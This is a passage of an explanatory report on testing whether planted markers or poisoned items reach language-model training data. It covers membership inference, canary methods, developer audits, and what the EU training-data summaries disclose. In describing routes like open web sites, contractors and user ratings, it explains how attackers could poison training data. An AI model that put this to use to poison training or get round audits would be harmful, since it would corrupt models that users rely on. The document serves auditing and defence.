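If a developer publishes its training data, as Olmo 3's developers did, the researcher can search for the marker directly. A match shows that the text got in, and the lack of one is evidence that it didn't, provided the researcher searches the final training mix and allows for rewording. The result does not extend to a closed model built from the same crawl, because that model's developer may have used other filters.

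### Asking a closed model

A researcher can test a closed model only by asking it questions. The researcher has to turn off web search, memory and any other tools, or the model may just read the page that contains the marker, as chatbots did with the hot-dog ranking.

A model may guess correctly, so a correct answer needs a comparison. One solution is to write 1,000 similar markers, publish one chosen at random and keep the other 999 secret. If the model has never seen any of them, the published marker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most familiar.

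Most research on this problem has no such comparison and instead uses membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tests generally rely on a model assigning a higher probability to text it has trained on. But predictable text can also get a high probability, and nobody outside the company has an identical model trained without the text in question, so it is hard to know how often the test gives a false alarm. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and colleagues put this objection in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites.

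The tests are also weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) studied the most powerful kind, which requires training many extra models for comparison. It worked on pretrained language models, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the test scores a text from the training data higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

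It helps if testers plant the text themselves. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a method for content owners who want to prove that a company trained on their work. They add canaries, which are markers designed to change how a model responds to certain questions if it trains on them. They can then set the false alarm rate in advance. Some canaries steer the model towards a topic instead of relying on exact words, and detection stayed above an AUC of 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. This suggests the method could also work in a study of developers who rewrite web pages.

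Even this may not be enough to find a few markers among many. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the researcher accepts a 1% false alarm rate. An AUC of 0.7 then means detecting about 6% of the texts that the model trained on, and an AUC of 0.86 means about 21%. If four of 100 markers reached the training data:

| | Real detections expected | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|
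| AUC of 0.7 | 4 × 0.06 ≈ 0.2 | 96 × 0.01 ≈ 1 |
| AUC of 0.86 | 4 × 0.21 ≈ 0.8 | 96 × 0.01 ≈ 1 |

With the weaker test, false alarms would outnumber real detections by about four to one. The two AUC figures come from different experiments, so this is only a rough comparison.

Many closed models return text without its probabilities, which makes it harder to test whether a page was in the training data. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates those probabilities from continuations that the model writes. On open models, its method did better than other tests with the same restriction, and matched or beat many tests that use the real probabilities. The missing probabilities may therefore be less of an obstacle than the faint trace that a single page leaves in a model.

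A marker study on a closed model can give good evidence that text entered the training data, but very little evidence that it didn't. A model may fail to recall a marker it trained on because it saw the text only once, or because later training made it less likely to repeat what it learned. Putting the same marker on many pages would leave a stronger trace, but deduplication might remove the copies, and the researcher would be testing only one marker instead of many.

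### What a developer can test

A developer can search its own training data instead of guessing from the model's answers. It can also submit test items as an outsider would, through a contractor's account, a chatbot user's ratings or a web page, and count how many reach the final training file. To learn how much poisoned data an attack needs and whether the effect lasts, it can train smaller models with and without the items and put them through its usual post-training. It could then check what people would see in normal use of the product.

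This is the only design that can measure access to private example answers and preference data, where the sceptics' case is strongest. However, outsiders have to trust the result, and a company could publish only the tests that went well. An independent auditor should therefore choose the tests and see all the results. The findings would also apply only to the data process at the time of the test, and small models may react differently from the full-sized one.

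Some audits need consent from people other than the developer. Any search of users' chats must comply with the privacy terms those users accepted. Contractors should know that their employer sometimes includes test items in their work, though not which ones. If an audit finds a weakness in a public dataset, the developer should tell its maintainer, since other companies may be using it too.

### Four things developers could publish

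- *The share of data from sources that anyone can write to.* This would be most useful separately for each training stage, because 1% of the web pages and 1% of the preference data are very different amounts of access.
- *Limits on each user's ratings.* Without a published limit, outsiders can't estimate how many accounts an attacker would need.
- *Provenance records.* These show where each item came from, when the developer collected it and which filters it passed. A developer could let auditors use them to trace a suspicious answer back to its source, without publishing the data.
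- *Rejected attacks.* Counts of deliberate manipulation that reviewers or filters caught, by route and date, would show how often people try.

A count of rejected attacks leaves out the ones nobody caught, but the developer can estimate those using test items. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted items, or 90%, and find 18 real attacks in the same period (all invented figures):

18 ÷ 0.9 = 20

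About two real attacks probably got through, assuming real attacks are as easy to spot as the test items. Attacks by a careful attacker would be harder to spot.

Publishing all of this would be somewhat risky, because an attacker who knew the exact limit on ratings could work out how many accounts to open. Developers could publish a range and give the exact limit to an auditor or regulator.

### What the EU template asks for

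The EU's form for training-data summaries doesn't directly require any of these four things. The European Commission designed it mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. It covers every training stage, but providers don't have to disclose the mix of sources, and they give the total amount of text only as one of three ranges. OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens".

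Providers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of content. Wikipedia made up about 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so a provider with a similar mix wouldn't have to name it. Providers also don't have to report what a model reads while answering unless the model learns from it, so they can leave out search results and most document stores.

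On the form, providers that run crawlers list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. With this list, a researcher could check which of the sites accept posts from strangers. The list would probably omit an attacker's own small site, but would include any large forum that supplied a lot of text.

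As of August 2026, no provider had named the specific sites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites", and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 does much the same. Most providers also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they had used, so a researcher who finds a marker in one month's crawl can't tell whether a given developer downloaded that crawl.

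On user data, the form requires little more than a yes or no and a general description of the services involved. OpenAI ticked "no" for interactions with the model itself but "yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Neither company's summary mentions rejected attacks or limits on ratings.

### What other documents add

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain even less information about data. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic lists public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and mentions deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods, but does not give each type's share of the data.

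The earlier card for Claude 4 was slightly more specific. A passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in among the sources, but does not give the amount from each. Anthropic says in its model training notice that it may also train on chats flagged for breaking its usage policy. People who misuse the chatbot may therefore be able to get their text into some of its training data, though perhaps only data for teaching a model to recognise misuse.

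Disclosure has improved, at least in quantity. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained that the 2025 model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 described their training data only very briefly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked one. The Lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to smaller and more open projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

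The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But the office won't check whether a provider trained on a particular text, so it can't determine whether a marker entered the training data.

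A researcher may be able to ask the provider instead. The Commission recommends that companies tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected works from a particular domain. Someone who wrote the pages around a marker would normally hold the copyright, so they could ask. The company doesn't have to answer. A "yes" would confirm only that it used something from the domain, so the researcher should ideally put a single marker page on each domain.
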